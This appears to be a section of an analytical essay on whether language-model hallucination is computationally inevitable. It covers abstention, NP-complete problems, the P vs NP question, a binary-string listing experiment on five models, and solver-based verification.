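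The computability argument also gives no error rate, since a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still answer almost all users correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every possible model wrong on infinitely many questions, but argues that such errors can be made very rare. For example, suppose users ask the first question with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, the third with probability ⅛, and so on. A model that is right about the first 30 questions and wrong about all the others errs about once in a billion questions asked. Observation 2, by contrast, gives an error rate near 100% for calibrated models on randomly chosen ciphertexts.

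The definitions also count abstention as an error, because each question has only one correct output. Kalai and colleagues cite the paper among works that call hallucination inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that combines a database with a calculator and abstains on anything outside its range.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept part of this reply. They write that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world". This is a weak conclusion, since a calculator that gives 11 for 3 + 8 is also wrong in a formal world where the answer is 12, and that is no reason to distrust it. They also say that their theorem does not apply to models with an external source of knowledge, such as a database.

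*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) treats refusal as a failure. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. A model that refuses fails to complete the task but does not state a falsehood.

### Hard combinatorial problems

Encryption is designed to be hard to break, but ordinary problems can also take too long to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The list of friendships contains all the necessary information, and checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 lookups. But there are far too many groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

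This problem is one of tens of thousands called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. "Fast" means that the method runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96%.

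Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue that existing language models, which run in polynomial time, must hallucinate on NP-complete problems if P ≠ NP. One example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Their claim concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time model that always answers is wrong about some formulas, but these may be rare or enormous. *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025) likewise describes exponential growth in solving time for such problems as a worst-case possibility.

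Encryption is secure only if typical messages and keys are hard to break. This is a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness, and even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish it. Observation 2 needs the stronger assumption to give an error rate for random prompts.

A recent discovery shows how far the worst case can be from any problem a computer will be given. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables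 and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so the algorithm makes no practical case easier.

Tests of language models use much smaller problems. Kalai and colleagues cite two earlier sets of tests, NPHardEval (2024) and GraphArena (2025), for examples of hard problems that lead to hallucination and are more natural than encryption. An error on such a test does not by itself show that the problem was too hard to compute, because a small case of an NP-complete problem can be easy for an ordinary program.

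The same doubt applies to an experiment by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so writing them all out takes exponential time whether or not P ≠ NP. Each model had three attempts at each length and passed if at least one was complete and correct.

| Model | Longest strings listed correctly |
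|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 letters |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 letters |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 letters |
| GPT-4 | 6 letters |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 letters |

All five models failed at seven letters, which the researchers took as support for their theory. But there are only 128 strings of that length, and a simple program can list them almost instantly. The full answer has 896 letters, far fewer than any of these models could write, so exponential growth cannot explain a failure at this size. The five, which date from 2024 or earlier, were more likely poor models for the task, as with letter counts.

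Training can also improve results on problems of this kind. *NP-Engine* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,000 computer-generated examples, with rewards for solutions that a program could verify. The trained model did significantly better than GPT-4o on ten hard tasks, including scheduling and route planning. Training cannot change how hard a problem is to compute, so if a model of that size could solve cases that GPT-4o could not, computing time was not what prevented GPT-4o from solving them. The result is weak evidence about larger cases, where there might be too many possibilities for either model to handle.

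Even when a solution is hard to find, a system can often avoid stating a false one. If it proposes a group of 300 mutual friends, a program can check every pair, and the system can abstain if the check fails. An invented birthday can't be caught this way without an outside source. Claims that no solution exists are harder to verify, because there may be no short proof to check. A model that always proposes a solution will be wrong whenever none exists. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) deals with cases that may have no solution, including minor embedding, a quantum computing task in which even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

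Another approach, which *DCP-Bench-Open* tests, is to have the language model translate a problem into formal constraints for a separate solver. If the translation is correct, the solver can search for a solution or try to prove that none exists. If the solver runs out of time, the system can answer "I don't know." The language model can still mistranslate the problem, in which case the solver's answer may be correct for the constraints but wrong for the original problem.
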